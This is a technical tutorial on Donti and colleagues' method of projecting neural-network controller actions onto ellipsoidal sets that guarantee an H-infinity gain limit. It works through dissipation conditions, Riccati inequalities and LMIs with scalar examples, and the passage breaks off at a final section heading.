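# Projecting neural network control policies onto H-infinity robust action sets

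## Background: feedback control, disturbances and the H-infinity gain

Control theory is the study of how to steer a physical system by measuring it and acting on it while it runs. Robust control seeks worst-case guarantees for systems that engineers know only roughly or that outside disturbances keep pushing off course. In H-infinity control, the guarantee is an upper limit on how strongly disturbances can affect the system. Neural network controllers often perform better than classical designs in ordinary conditions, but they come with no such guarantee. One way to provide it is to move each action the network outputs to the nearest action that respects the limit before applying it to the system.

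### The plant and the policy

Engineers call the system under control the plant. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) tests this kind of correction on several simulated plants, including a small power grid. The grid's state x at any moment consists of three numbers: how far the voltage is from its proper value, how far the frequency is from its own, and how much power a diesel generator is producing. The action u consists of the two currents that the controller can set, one at a storage device and one at the inverter of the solar panels. The disturbance w is the gap between the power that customers demand and the power that the panels produce. Customers and clouds determine this gap, and the controller cannot change it.

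The standard model of such a plant is linear:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw

The left side is the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A describes how the state changes without actions or disturbances, B how the actions affect it, and G how the disturbance affects it. For the grid, A is 3 × 3, B is 3 × 2, and G is 3 × 1. All three matrices are constant and known. The plant should rest at x = 0.

A policy maps the current state to an action. The action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. This loop is called feedback. The simplest useful policy is linear, u = Kx, where the matrix K is the same for all states.

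The plant dx/dt = x + u + w, with one state x, one action u and one disturbance w, is simple enough to solve by hand. It is unstable because, when u and w are zero, any deviation of x from zero grows exponentially. The policy u = -2x changes the equation to dx/dt = -x + w, and the state then decays towards zero whenever the disturbance stops.

### Safe on the worst day, costly on the others

Comparing policies requires a cost, usually the integral over time of x'Qx + u'Ru, where the prime marks a transpose and the matrices Q and R weight deviations and control effort. For the power grid, Donti and colleagues put a weight of 1 on the voltage and frequency deviations and 0.1 on everything else. The linear policy that minimises this cost when there are no disturbances is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR.

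In the scalar plant with Q = R = 1, the policy u = -kx started from x(0) has a cost of (1 + k²)/(2(k - 1)) times x(0)². The cost is lowest at k ≈ 2.41, where it is 2.41 x(0)². With k = 4 it is 2.83 x(0)², about 17 per cent more. The extra control effort helps only when a disturbance acts on the plant.

Robust linear design often involves this kind of trade-off, because a single matrix K has to serve every state and every disturbance in the class, including a worst case that may hardly ever occur. Donti and colleagues attribute the poor average performance of robust controllers to this simplicity. Proofs of stability often require linear policies, which cannot use a low gain in one region of states and a high gain in another. Dropping the robustness requirement is not safe either. In his lecture slides on robust control, *ECE1659H*, Simpson-Porco (2023) recalls that the optimal controllers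 of the 1960s looked very robust when they could measure the whole state. Doyle showed in 1978 that the guarantee disappears once the controller has to estimate the state from partial measurements.

Reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network as the policy. The network acts on the plant or a simulation of it, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the cost incurred. Because the policy need not be linear, the average cost can fall considerably. But that average covers only the states and disturbances that came up in training. Training does not constrain the network's output in other states, and unusual disturbances drive the plant into them. This is why, as Donti and colleagues observe, deep reinforcement learning has stayed mostly in simulators and in tightly controlled settings where failures do little harm or cannot happen.

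Existing proofs about learning in robust control concern policies simpler than deep networks. Guo and Hu (2022) prove in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* that a search over the entries of K can find the best linear policy for H-infinity control, even though the problem is neither convex nor smooth. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) write in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* that rigorous guarantees are still scarce for linear controllers that receive only partial measurements, and they add some. They also point out that classical methods already solve the linear design problem when the model is known. These results don't cover the output of a deep network at a state it didn't encounter in training.

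### Energy, gain and the H-infinity norm

To limit the effect of disturbances, we need a way to measure signals that vary over time. The energy of a signal w is the integral of |w(t)|² over all time, and its size, or L2 norm, is the square root of the energy. The performance output z stacks the weighted state and the weighted action so that |z|² = x'Qx + u'Ru. Its energy is therefore the quadratic cost from above.

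A "bounded disturbance" here means, in the first instance, one with finite total energy. Simpson-Porco warns that such a signal need not stay bounded in size. For example, if the nth pulse in a train has height n and lasts 1/n⁴ seconds, its energy is 1/n², so the total energy is finite (about 1.64) even though the pulses grow without limit. Conversely, a modest shortfall of solar power that never ends has infinite energy. The theory still covers such a shortfall if we count energy only up to some time T, because Simpson-Porco shows that a limit valid for finite-energy disturbances also holds up to every finite T.

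The L2 gain compares the size of the output z with the size of the disturbance w. A plant under a given policy, starting from x = 0, meets the limit gamma if, for every disturbance of finite energy, the size of z is at most gamma times the size of w. With gamma = 2, the output energy can be at most four times the disturbance energy, because energy is the square of size.

When both the plant and the policy are linear, the gain can also be described in terms of frequency. A sinusoidal disturbance eventually produces a sinusoidal output of the same frequency, scaled by some factor. With several disturbances and outputs, this is the largest factor over all their combinations. The peak of this factor over all frequencies is the H-infinity norm, and it equals the smallest gamma that the system meets. The name comes from the Hardy space H∞, a class of functions that Zames brought into control theory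 in 1981.

For the scalar plant under u = -kx, the gain peaks at frequency zero, and the norm is √(1 + k²)/(k - 1). The policy with k = 2 stabilises the plant, but its norm of 2.24 exceeds the limit gamma = 2. The policy with the lowest cost in calm conditions, k ≈ 2.41, has a norm of 1.85. Raising k from 2.41 to 4 lowers the norm to 1.37 but increases the cost in calm conditions by 17 per cent.

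Guo and Hu give an equivalent definition in discrete time, where the squared norm is the highest quadratic cost that an adversary can cause with a disturbance of unit energy. The H2 norm measures average amplification instead. It adds up the squared amplification over all frequencies and gives the long-run variance of the output when the disturbance is white noise. The average can be very different from the worst case. Simpson-Porco describes a resonant system that responds only in a narrow band around one frequency. As the band narrows, the H2 norm shrinks to zero while the H-infinity norm stays at 1, so white noise would barely disturb the system, but a disturbance at the resonant frequency would pass through undiminished. Mixed H2/H-infinity design, a classical compromise, improves average performance while keeping the H-infinity norm below a set number. The projection method has much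 the same aim but uses a neural network in place of the linear policy.

With a neural policy, the closed loop is no longer linear. A sinusoidal input no longer produces a single sinusoid as output, so there is no frequency-response curve whose peak gives the H-infinity norm. The ratio of output to input energy is still defined, so an H-infinity specification for a neural policy is a limit on the L2 gain.

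### Storage functions and the dissipation condition

Checking the gain directly would mean trying every possible disturbance over all time. Lyapunov's idea, from about 1890, replaces this kind of check with a condition at each instant. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at x = 0, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory of the undisturbed plant. If dV/dt ≤ -alpha V for some alpha > 0, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(-alpha t).

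The usual choice is V(x) = x'Px with P positive definite, meaning that x'Px > 0 for every nonzero x. The distance of the state from zero then stays below a constant multiple of its starting value times e^(-alpha t/2), a property called exponential stability. With alpha = 0.1, V halves at least once every 6.9 units of time.

Once disturbances act, V can no longer fall at every moment, because a strong push may raise it. Dissipativity theory allows this but limits the rise. It treats V as a storage function, a measure of something like energy held in the plant, and limits its rate of change by a supply rate that depends on the disturbance and the output. Donti and colleagues use this dissipation condition, required at every moment:

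dV/dt + alpha V + sigma (x'Qx + u'Ru - gamma² |w|²) ≤ 0

The term dV/dt is the change in stored energy, and alpha V forces V to decay exponentially when w = 0. Inside the bracket, x'Qx + u'Ru is the rate at which the performance output accumulates energy, and gamma² |w|² is the allowance for the current disturbance, so a larger disturbance permits more growth in V and the output. The positive constant sigma converts between units of V and units of output energy. Integrating the condition over time, starting from rest, shows that the L2 gain is at most gamma.

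For example, if P = 4, sigma = 1, alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 2 in the scalar plant, then V = 4x² and dV/dt = 8x(x + u + w). At x = 1, with the action u = -2 and no disturbance, the left side of the condition is -8 + 0.4 + 5 = -2.6, so the condition holds. With the same action and w = 1, the disturbance cancels the correction and dV/dt is zero. The left side becomes 0.4 + 5 - 4 = 1.4, so the condition fails. With the same disturbance, the action u = -4 satisfies the condition because the left side is -16 + 0.4 + 17 - 4 = -2.6.

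At x = 1, the terms that contain w are 8w - 4w². Their sum is largest at w = 1, so a disturbance larger than that would not make the condition harder to satisfy. The allowance grows with the square of the disturbance, while the disturbance's effect on V grows only in proportion to it, so an action can satisfy the condition for every w, however large. The allowed set C(x) consists of all actions that do so at state x.

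### Convex sets, projections and matrix inequalities

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a ring. The Euclidean projection of a point onto a set is the nearest point in the set, so a point already in the set stays where it is. A closed convex set has exactly one nearest point. A ring may have many, since its centre is equally far from every point on the inner edge.

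An ellipsoid is a stretched and possibly tilted ball. It consists of the points u for which (u - c)'E(u - c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and E is a positive definite matrix. It is an interval when the action u has one component and an ellipse when u has two. The allowed set C(x) is an ellipsoid, so it is convex.

A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix F to be negative semidefinite, meaning that v'Fv ≤ 0 for every vector v. The entries of F depend linearly on some unknowns, possibly with constants added. (Some LMIs require the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference.) The solutions form a convex set, which makes the search for them tractable. An early example is Lyapunov's test, under which the undisturbed plant dx/dt = Ax is stable exactly when some positive definite P makes A'P + PA negative definite.

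Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, describe how this took decades to become a general tool. Soviet engineers solved small cases by hand in the 1940s, graphical tests followed in the 1960s, and in 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point algorithms that solve LMIs numerically and quickly. Boyd and colleagues reduce a wide range of control problems to LMIs and therefore consider those problems solved.

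### The method and where it came from

The projection method's specification consists of the weights Q and R, the limit gamma and the decay rate alpha. Before the controller runs, a numerical solver finds a matrix P and a linear policy that together meet the dissipation condition, and P then stays fixed. P and the current state x determine an ellipsoid of actions that satisfy the condition for every disturbance. The neural network outputs an action, and the projection moves it to the nearest point of the ellipsoid, or leaves it unchanged if it already lies inside. Only the projected action reaches the plant. The network and the projection together form the projected policy, and training adjusts the network with the projection in place.

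Donti, Roderick, Fazlyab and Kolter published the method in 2020 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. H-infinity control is one of three settings they treat; the other two describe uncertainty in the plant model itself. They reason that it is hard to prove anything about the global behaviour of an arbitrary nonlinear policy, but easy to require each action to satisfy a known condition. If every action satisfies it, the guarantee holds without any analysis of the network.

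The matrix P and its associated linear policy come from the LMI methods that Boyd and colleagues set out. The projection comes from more recent work on differentiable optimisation layers, which are parts of a neural network whose output is the solution of an optimisation problem. Amos and Kolter built such a layer for quadratic programs in 2017, and others extended the idea to wider classes of problems. Training a network requires derivatives of the cost with respect to its weights, and these layers provide those derivatives through the solution of the optimisation problem. The network can therefore learn which proposals still perform well after projection.

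## The set of actions that meet the H-infinity condition

Once a solver has found P, the dissipation condition contains three quantities that change over time: the state x, the action u and the disturbance w. The controller measures x and chooses u, but an action in the allowed set C(x) must satisfy the condition for every w, so the first step is to eliminate w. Donti and colleagues do this in an appendix, using the familiar calculation for a quadratic inequality with matrices in place of numbers.

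### Removing the disturbance

Since V = x'Px, its rate of change is 2x'P(Ax + Bu + Gw). Substituting this into the dissipation condition and grouping the terms gives

x'(PA + A'P + alpha P + sigma Q)x + 2x'PBu + sigma u'Ru + 2x'PGw - sigma gamma² |w|² ≤ 0

Because no term in the H-infinity condition multiplies the action u by the disturbance w, the worst disturbance at a given state is the same for every action. The controller can therefore compute it before the network outputs an action.

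Only the last two terms, the disturbance's push on V and the allowance for it, involve w. A signal with finite energy can still take any value at a single moment, so the search for their largest sum has to run over all vectors w. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the worst-case disturbance:

w* = G'Px/(sigma gamma²)

The worst-case disturbance w* points in the direction that raises V fastest, and its size grows in proportion to the state. A larger gamma makes w* smaller, because the allowance then exceeds the disturbance's effect on V at a smaller w. The sum of these two terms is largest at w = w*, where it equals x'PGG'Px/(sigma gamma²).

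In the scalar plant, w* = 4x/4 = x, so the worst disturbance pushes the state away from zero with strength |x|. The controller uses this value, whether or not the disturbance is likely to occur, because an action that meets the H-infinity condition at w* meets it at every other disturbance too.

Putting w* into the condition leaves an inequality in the action alone:

sigma u'Ru + 2x'PBu + x'Mx ≤ 0

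where M = PA + A'P + alpha P + sigma Q + PGG'P/(sigma gamma²). For the scalar plant this is

u² + 8xu + 13.4x² ≤ 0

The number 13.4 is the sum of 8 for the plant's instability, 0.4 for the required decay rate, 1 for the weight on the state and 4 for the worst disturbance. All four make the condition harder to meet. Only the middle term, 8xu, can make the left side negative, because it is negative when u and x have opposite signs.

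### Completing the square

The inequality already describes an ellipsoid, but it does not show where the ellipsoid lies or how large it is. Completing the square does. The centre, or central action, is

c = -(1/sigma) R⁻¹B'Px

and the allowed set consists of all actions u for which

(u - c)' sigma R (u - c) ≤ x'Nx

with the slack matrix

N = (1/sigma) PBR⁻¹B'P - (PA + A'P + alpha P + sigma Q + PGG'P/(sigma gamma²))

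The first part of N measures how much the best action can achieve at a given state. The bracket, M, measures how much the action must achieve. The difference is the slack, which equals x'Nx at state x.

The central action is a linear function of the state, with the same form as the LQR policy but a different P. It is the safest action in the sense that it minimizes the left side of the dissipation condition under the worst disturbance. The minimum value is -x'Nx.

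Completing the square in w as well puts the whole dissipation condition into one line:

(u - c)' sigma R (u - c) - sigma gamma² |w - w*|² - x'Nx ≤ 0

Moving the action away from the centre reduces the slack in the condition, while any difference between the actual disturbance and the worst one restores some. For the scalar plant at x = 1, the condition is (u + 4)² - 4(w - 1)² - 2.6 ≤ 0. The action u = -2 fails it for all disturbances between about 0.41 and 1.59 and meets it for all others.

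The same line shows how not knowing w limits the controller. If it could measure that w = 0, it could use any action between -6.57 and -1.43 at x = 1. Since it cannot measure w, it must choose from the narrower interval of actions that also meet the condition at w = 1.

### The allowed interval in the scalar plant

With P = 4, the central action is c = -4x and the slack is N = 16 - 13.4 = 2.6. The allowed actions lie within √2.6|x| ≈ 1.61|x| of c. At x = 1, they range from -5.61 to -2.39.

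Suppose the network proposes -3 at that state. This action lies inside the interval, so the projection leaves it unchanged. An action of -1 is too weak to hold the state against the worst disturbance, so the projection replaces it with -2.39, the nearest allowed action, rather than with the central action, -4. The network therefore keeps most of its influence over what happens.

A proposal of -7 also fails because it uses too much control effort. The projection weakens it to -5.61. The original action would drive the state towards zero very quickly, with V falling at a rate of 40 under the worst disturbance. But the specification limits the energy of the performance output, which includes control effort. That energy would accumulate at a rate of 1 + 49 = 50, against a disturbance allowance of only 4. With the small decay term, the left side comes to -40 + 0.4 + 50 - 4 = 6.4.

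Whether a proposal passes depends on the state. At x = 0.25 the allowed interval runs from -1.40 to -0.60, and the proposal of -1, which failed at x = 1, is the central action. At x = -1 the interval runs from 2.39 to 5.61, the mirror image of the interval at x = 1.

When plotted against the state x, the allowed actions u fill the wedge between the lines u = -2.39x and u = -5.61x, on both sides of zero. A linear policy u = -kx is a single line, while a neural policy can follow any curve that stays within the wedge. The LQR policy for this plant, with k ≈ 2.41, lies just inside the wedge. The policy u = -2x lies outside it because it exceeds the limit gamma = 2.

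The specification controls the width of the wedge. The table keeps P = 4 and sigma = 1 and varies the other two numbers.

| gamma | alpha | Slack N | Allowed actions at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.82 | -6.20 to -1.80 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | -5.61 to -2.39 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | -4.59 to -3.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | -0.51 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | -5 to -3 |
| 2 | 1 | -1 | none |

A stricter limit on the gain or a faster decay rate narrows the interval around the same centre until nothing is left. An empty row means only that P = 4 cannot certify the specification. Another P might, and in practice an engineer who changed the specification would also compute a new P, which would move the centre. Even then, a looser gamma leaves the network more room to improve average performance. Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear H∞ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, proposes tuning gamma to balance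 robustness and average performance.

### Shape, position and size with several actions

When the action has several components, the interval becomes an ellipsoid. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of R, and the half-length of each axis is √(x'Nx/(sigma r)), where r is the corresponding eigenvalue. The directions of the axes and the ratios between their lengths therefore depend only on R, not on the state. An action component with a heavy weight gets a short axis, because moving away from the centre in that direction adds more to the cost.

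A second actuator in the scalar plant shows how this works. Let the plant be dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂ + w, and let effort on the second actuator cost four times as much, so that R has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. With everything else as before, M is still 13.4. The first part of N rises from 16 to 16 + 4 = 20, and the slack becomes 6.6. At x = 1 the allowed set is the ellipse

(u₁ + 4)² + 4(u₂ + 1)² ≤ 6.6

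The allowed set is an ellipse centred at (-4, -1), so at the centre the actuator with the smaller weight acts four times as strongly as the other. The half-axes are 2.57 and 1.28, so that actuator also has twice the range. The set would be a disc if both actions had equal weights, such as the 0.1 that Donti and colleagues put on both currents in the power grid. In their H-infinity experiment, the plant has five states, three actions and two disturbances, and they draw the square root of R at random, so the allowed set is a tilted ellipsoid in three dimensions.

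Boyd and colleagues give formulas for the size of any ellipsoid written as a quadratic inequality. In our notation, the diameter is 2√(x'Nx/(sigma r)), where r is the smallest eigenvalue of R, and the volume is proportional to x'Nx raised to the power of half the number of actions. With three actions, doubling the state multiplies x'Nx by four and the volume by eight.

The ellipsoid's position and size depend on the state x. Doubling x doubles the distance of the centre from zero and the length of every axis, so the set keeps its proportions along any straight line of states through the origin. Two states of equal size on different lines may have very different slack, depending on how easily the actuators can lower V from each state.

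At states where B'Px = 0, a small action has no effect on dV/dt. The central action is then zero, and the plant's own dynamics must satisfy the condition. Control effort still counts in the condition, so the allowed set is an ellipsoid around zero whose size depends on the margin by which the plant meets the condition with no action. The scalar plant is in such a state only at x = 0, but a plant with more states than actions always has others, because B'Px = 0 then imposes fewer equations than unknowns.

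At x = 0 the ellipsoid shrinks to the single action zero. The dissipation condition there reduces to u'Ru ≤ gamma² |w|², and since w may be zero, u must be zero too. An ordinary neural network need not output zero when its input is zero, and a nonzero action at x = 0 would keep driving a plant away from rest. The projection sets this action to zero for any network weights.

### Empty sets, single points and the constant sigma

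The allowed set contains at least one action at every state exactly when N is positive semidefinite, meaning that x'Nx is never negative. The central action is in the set whenever x'Nx ≥ 0. If x'Nx < 0, the set is empty, because the left side of the ellipsoid inequality is a weighted square and cannot be negative. Donti and colleagues ensure that the set is never empty by solving for a linear policy u = Kx together with P, which guarantees that the set always contains Kx. This action can be anywhere in the ellipsoid, not only at its centre.

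Their proof then treats x'Nx as strictly positive and divides by its square root to write the set in the form |Ãu + b̃| ≤ 1, which their projection algorithm accepts. This is a division by zero at x = 0 and at any other state where x'Nx = 0. The LMI does not exclude such states because it permits equality. Boyd and colleagues assume the strict inequality in their description of an ellipsoid to rule out empty sets and single points.

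The theorem itself survives, since a single point is still a non-empty convex set. The trouble is in the computation. For the scalar plant at x = 0.001 the coefficient à is already about 620, and it grows without limit as the state settles towards zero, which is where a good controller takes it. Writing the set as

|(sigma R)^(1/2) (u - c)| ≤ √(x'Nx)

avoids the division. When the right side is zero, the projection simply returns the central action.

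A second slip concerns sigma. The theorem of Donti and colleagues gives the formula for the allowed set with sigma = 1, but the LMI it refers to leaves sigma free, and their proof keeps it throughout. Dividing the dissipation condition by sigma shows that only the ratio P/sigma matters. A solver could therefore return P = 2 and sigma = 0.5 for the scalar plant, which describes exactly the same allowed set as P = 4 and sigma = 1. Someone who put P = 2 into the theorem's formula would get

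u² + 4xu + 6.2x² ≤ 0

The slack is now 4 - 6.2 = -2.2, and no action passes at any state other than zero.

Despite this mistake, any action that satisfies the theorem's formula also satisfies the dissipation condition with sigma = 1, which is enough to guarantee the limit gamma. But the mistake can leave the set of allowed actions empty, so that the projection has no solution. Keeping sigma in the formula, or setting it to 1 before solving for P, fixes this.

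### Good policies that the set leaves out

A policy whose actions always lie in the allowed set meets the specification, but a policy can also meet it with actions outside the set. In the scalar plant, the policy u = -10x has an H-infinity norm of 1.12, well below the limit of 2, and the undisturbed state decays quickly under it. This policy lies far outside the wedge for P = 4, but it would be the central action for P = 10. The set for a given P contains the actions that its storage function can certify, so the set changes with P.

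Some policies that meet the specification fall outside the set for every P. Under u = -2.3x, for example, the norm is 1.93 and V decays much faster than alpha = 0.1 requires, so the policy meets both parts. But the dissipation condition combines the two parts in one inequality, which requires the decay term even while a disturbance is acting. This is slightly stricter than the specification, and no P satisfies the inequality for this policy.

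*State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* gives formulas for all linear controllers that keep the H-infinity norm of a linear closed loop below gamma. Each controller corresponds to a choice of a free parameter, which is a stable system that does not amplify its input. These controllers are whole dynamical systems, and a neural network would have to be one of them to benefit from the result. The set C(x) is cruder. It contains actions at one state, for one fixed P, and checking an action takes a few multiplications.

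The derivation also works for some nonlinear plants. It relies on u and w entering the plant equation linearly and separately, but the state can enter nonlinearly, and the inequality will still be quadratic in the action. Urieli builds on this for plants whose dynamics a polynomial can approximate, arguing that the linear model restricts the allowed actions unnecessarily. A patent application, *Vehicle Control Systems Including Neural Network Control Policies with Non-Linear H-Infinity Robustness* (2026), contains an inequality of the same kind, with matrices that depend on the state. The projection step stays much the same in that setting, and the hard part is finding a suitable P.

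## Finding the matrix that defines the ellipsoid

For the allowed set to contain an action at every state, P must make the slack matrix N positive semidefinite. Written out as a requirement on P, this is

PA + A'P + alpha P + sigma Q + PGG'P/(sigma gamma²) - (1/sigma) PBR⁻¹B'P ≤ 0

where "≤ 0" means that the matrix on the left is negative semidefinite. Control theorists call this a Riccati inequality, a name for matrix inequalities that are quadratic in the unknown P. For the scalar plant it reads 0.75P² - 2.1P - 1 ≥ 0, which holds for every P from about 3.21 upwards.

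The classical approach replaces the inequality with an equation and solves that. Equality makes N zero, so the allowed set at each state contains only the central action, and the projection would return the same linear policy regardless of the network's output. In the scalar plant, for example, P = 3.21 allows only u = -3.21x. P must therefore satisfy the inequality strictly for the network to affect the action.

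### From a Riccati inequality to an LMI

The Riccati inequality contains quadratic terms in P with both signs, so convex solvers do not accept it in that form. Donti and colleagues therefore search for P together with a linear policy u = Kx. Considering only linear policies excludes no valid P. If any actions satisfy the condition at every state, then N is positive semidefinite, and the central action, which is linear in the state, satisfies it too.

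With u = Kx, the left side of the dissipation condition is a quadratic expression in x and w together. Its matrix is

```
(A+BK)'P + P(A+BK) + alpha P + sigma(Q + K'RK)      PG
G'P                                                 -sigma gamma² I
```

and the condition holds for every state and disturbance when this matrix is negative semidefinite. The next tool is the Schur complement. A matrix with blocks X and Z in its top row and Z' and -W in its bottom row, with W positive definite, is negative semidefinite exactly when X + ZW⁻¹Z' is. Applied here, it removes the disturbance and leaves

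(A+BK)'P + P(A+BK) + alpha P + sigma(Q + K'RK) + PGG'P/(sigma gamma²) ≤ 0

This is the worst-case calculation for w over again, in matrix form. The unknowns P and K still multiply each other. Multiplying on the left and right by S = P⁻¹ does not change whether the matrix is negative semidefinite, and with the new unknowns Y = KS and mu = 1/sigma the inequality becomes

AS + SA' + BY + Y'B' + alpha S + (1/mu)(SQS + Y'RY) + mu GG'/gamma² ≤ 0

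Everything is now linear except the squares SQS and Y'RY. Both have a plus sign, so the Schur complement, used in the other direction, can move them into the border of a larger matrix:

```
AS + SA' + BY + Y'B' + alpha S + mu GG'/gamma²    SQ^(1/2)    Y'R^(1/2)
Q^(1/2)S                                          -mu I       0
R^(1/2)Y                                          0           -mu I
```

Requiring this matrix to be negative semidefinite, with S positive definite and mu positive, is an LMI in S, Y and mu. Once a solver has found them, P = S⁻¹, K = YS⁻¹ and sigma = 1/mu. For a plant with five states and three actions, the size Donti and colleagues use, the matrix is 13 × 13 and S and Y contain 30 unknowns in total. This is a small problem for current solvers.

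The change of variables is standard. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (Caverly and Forbes, 2019), a reference collection of such manipulations, gives the same steps without the decay term. *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (2026) uses closely related steps in discrete time.

In the scalar plant, with mu = 1, the LMI can be drawn. It becomes

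(S + 1.05)² + (Y + 1)² ≤ 1.85

which is a disc centred at S = -1.05 and Y = -1. Only the cap of the disc with S > 0 counts. Each point in the cap stands for a value of P and a linear policy that P certifies. The line S = 0.25, which is P = 4, crosses the cap from Y = -1.40 to Y = -0.60, and dividing by S gives back the gains from 5.61 down to 2.39. At the tip of the cap S is 0.311 and Y is -1. This is P = 3.21 with its single policy.

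The central policy always corresponds to Y = -mu R⁻¹B', which does not depend on S, so a designer who only wants a valid P can fix Y at this value and solve for S alone. Keeping Y free matters when the solver selects among valid solutions by the cost of the linear policy.

### Fixing the scale

The LMI is homogeneous in S, Y and mu, so multiplying all three by the same positive number multiplies the whole matrix by that number and keeps it negative semidefinite. K and the ratio P/sigma do not change, so we can set mu, and hence sigma, to 1 before solving without loss of generality. Donti and colleagues point this out for their norm-bounded plant model, and it also holds here.

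Fixing mu also matters for the minimisation, because the objective, described below, grows in proportion to S and Y. If mu were free, a solver could keep lowering the objective by shrinking S, Y and mu together towards zero, without changing the policy.

A matrix P from a textbook routine may also be scaled differently. The LMI in Caverly and Forbes has -gamma times the identity in both lower diagonal blocks, which is equivalent to setting sigma = 1/gamma. Designers must multiply P from this LMI by gamma before using it in formulas that assume sigma = 1. For example, if gamma = 2, a solution P = 2 becomes P = 4.

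### Choosing gamma, alpha and the weights

The numbers in the specification determine which P are valid. The table below shows the smallest valid P, which comes from the Riccati inequality for the scalar plant. The last two columns compare the weakest constant gain k, in u = -kx, that meets the specification with the weakest gain that any P can certify.

| gamma | alpha | Smallest valid P | Weakest gain that meets the specification | Weakest gain that some P certifies |
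|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.77 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.21 | 2.22 | 2.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.21 | 3.30 | 3.44 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 12.56 | 11.44 | 11.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.31 | 2.22 | 3.15 |

A lower gamma requires stronger control, and the required strength rises steeply near gamma = 1. No P works for gamma at or below 1, because the action and the disturbance enter this plant in the same way. Holding the state steady against a constant disturbance therefore takes an action at least as large as the disturbance, and that action counts in full towards the output.

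Zheng, Pai and Tang (2024), in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II*, analyze the same plant with the sign of the action reversed. They find that the norm approaches 1 only as the gain goes to infinity, and that no solution of the LMI attains it. In discrete time, however, Guo and Hu prove that the norm grows without limit as the gain does, and that some finite gain is best.

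This makes the usual textbook objective a poor one for the projection. Caverly and Forbes choose S and Y to minimise gamma, which on the scalar plant would push the gain towards infinity. If a plant does attain its minimum gamma, N must be singular there, because otherwise gamma could be lowered further. Only one action is then allowed at some nonzero states. The designer can instead find the minimum by bisection, as Soleymani and Jaillet do for controllers with partial measurements, and then set gamma well above it.

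The decay rate alpha multiplies S in the LMI, so it has to be a fixed number rather than another unknown. Soleymani and Jaillet warn that the usual non-strict H-infinity inequality does not by itself imply stability, but with a positive alpha it does. A large alpha, however, restricts which gains can be certified. In the last row of the table, alpha is set to a decay rate that every gain above 1.5 already provides, yet the weakest certifiable gain rises from 2.31 to 3.15, because the dissipation condition requires the decay even under a disturbance. A small alpha is therefore the sensible choice unless the application needs a certified rate.

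Only the sizes of Q and R relative to gamma² matter, so doubling both has the same effect as halving gamma². In the scalar plant, R matters more than Q. Raising R from 1 to 2 increases the smallest valid P from 3.21 to 8.85, and no P is valid at R = 4. Raising Q from 1 to 4 increases the smallest valid P only from 3.21 to 4.10.

The specification and the training cost can use different weights. Donti and colleagues use the same quadratic cost for both, mainly to compare their method with others, but their networks can train on any cost. An engineer could keep R small in the specification to get a large set of robust actions and still penalise control effort heavily in training.

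### What the solver is asked to minimise

Many pairs of P and K satisfy the LMI, and the solver needs a rule for choosing one. Donti and colleagues minimise

tr(QS) + tr(RYS⁻¹Y')

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They write this objective out for the norm-bounded model and then use the P that comes with K to build the projection. With the H-infinity LMI and mu = 1, the objective is an upper bound on the average cost of the linear policy when the disturbance is white noise of a fixed strength. The result is a mixed H2/H-infinity design.

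Minimizing the objective gives a sensible linear policy, but the objective does not measure whether the set around that policy is useful. For the scalar plant, the objective is (1 + k²)/P, which is smallest at k = 3.21 and P = 14.1. The resulting policy, u = -3.21x, is the same one that P = 3.21 singles out, but P = 14.1 allows gains from 3.21 to 24.99. The wedge is therefore very wide, and the linear policy lies on its low-gain edge.

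In calm conditions, the cost rises as the gain increases above 2.41. The smallest gain in this wedge is 3.21, so no policy in it, linear or not, does better than u = -3.21x, whose cost is 2.56 x(0)². A network trained in this wedge for calm conditions could at best reproduce this linear policy, which it was supposed to improve on. The LQR policy has a lower cost, 2.41 x(0)², and meets the specification, but it lies outside the wedge.

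### What a single P leaves out

Every constant gain above 2.22 keeps the true L2 gain of the scalar plant within 2. Each P admits only part of that range.

| P | Gains k allowed in u = -kx |
|---|---|
| 3.21 | 3.21 only |
| 4 | 2.39 to 5.61 |
| 5 | 2.31 to 7.69 |
| 10 | 2.72 to 17.28 |
| 14.1 | 3.21 to 24.99 |
| 40 | 6.61 to 73.39 |

The ranges overlap without being nested, so no single P is the most permissive. The upper limit exists because V bounds the remaining cost. With no disturbance, integrating the dissipation condition from x(0) shows that the policy's remaining cost is at most P x(0)² when sigma = 1. A gain of 50 costs about 25.5 x(0)² because its control input is very large at the start, while P = 4 allows only 4 x(0)². A larger P can allow this cost, but it gives a looser bound on the cost from a given starting state.

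The lower limit comes from the disturbance. In this plant the worst-case disturbance is w* = Px/4, so at x = 1 it is 1 for P = 4 and 2.5 for P = 10. A weak gain that withstands the first disturbance fails against the second. The worst case is larger for P = 10 because the storage function has a higher value for the same state deviation, so pushing the state away counts for more, not because the actual disturbances are stronger.

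A fixed quadratic V is conservative in this sense. The loss is mild in the scalar plant, since for every gain above 2.31 there is a P that certifies it. But no single P can certify a gain of 2.4 in one region of states and 30 in another, and a network might use both.

### Choosing P for room

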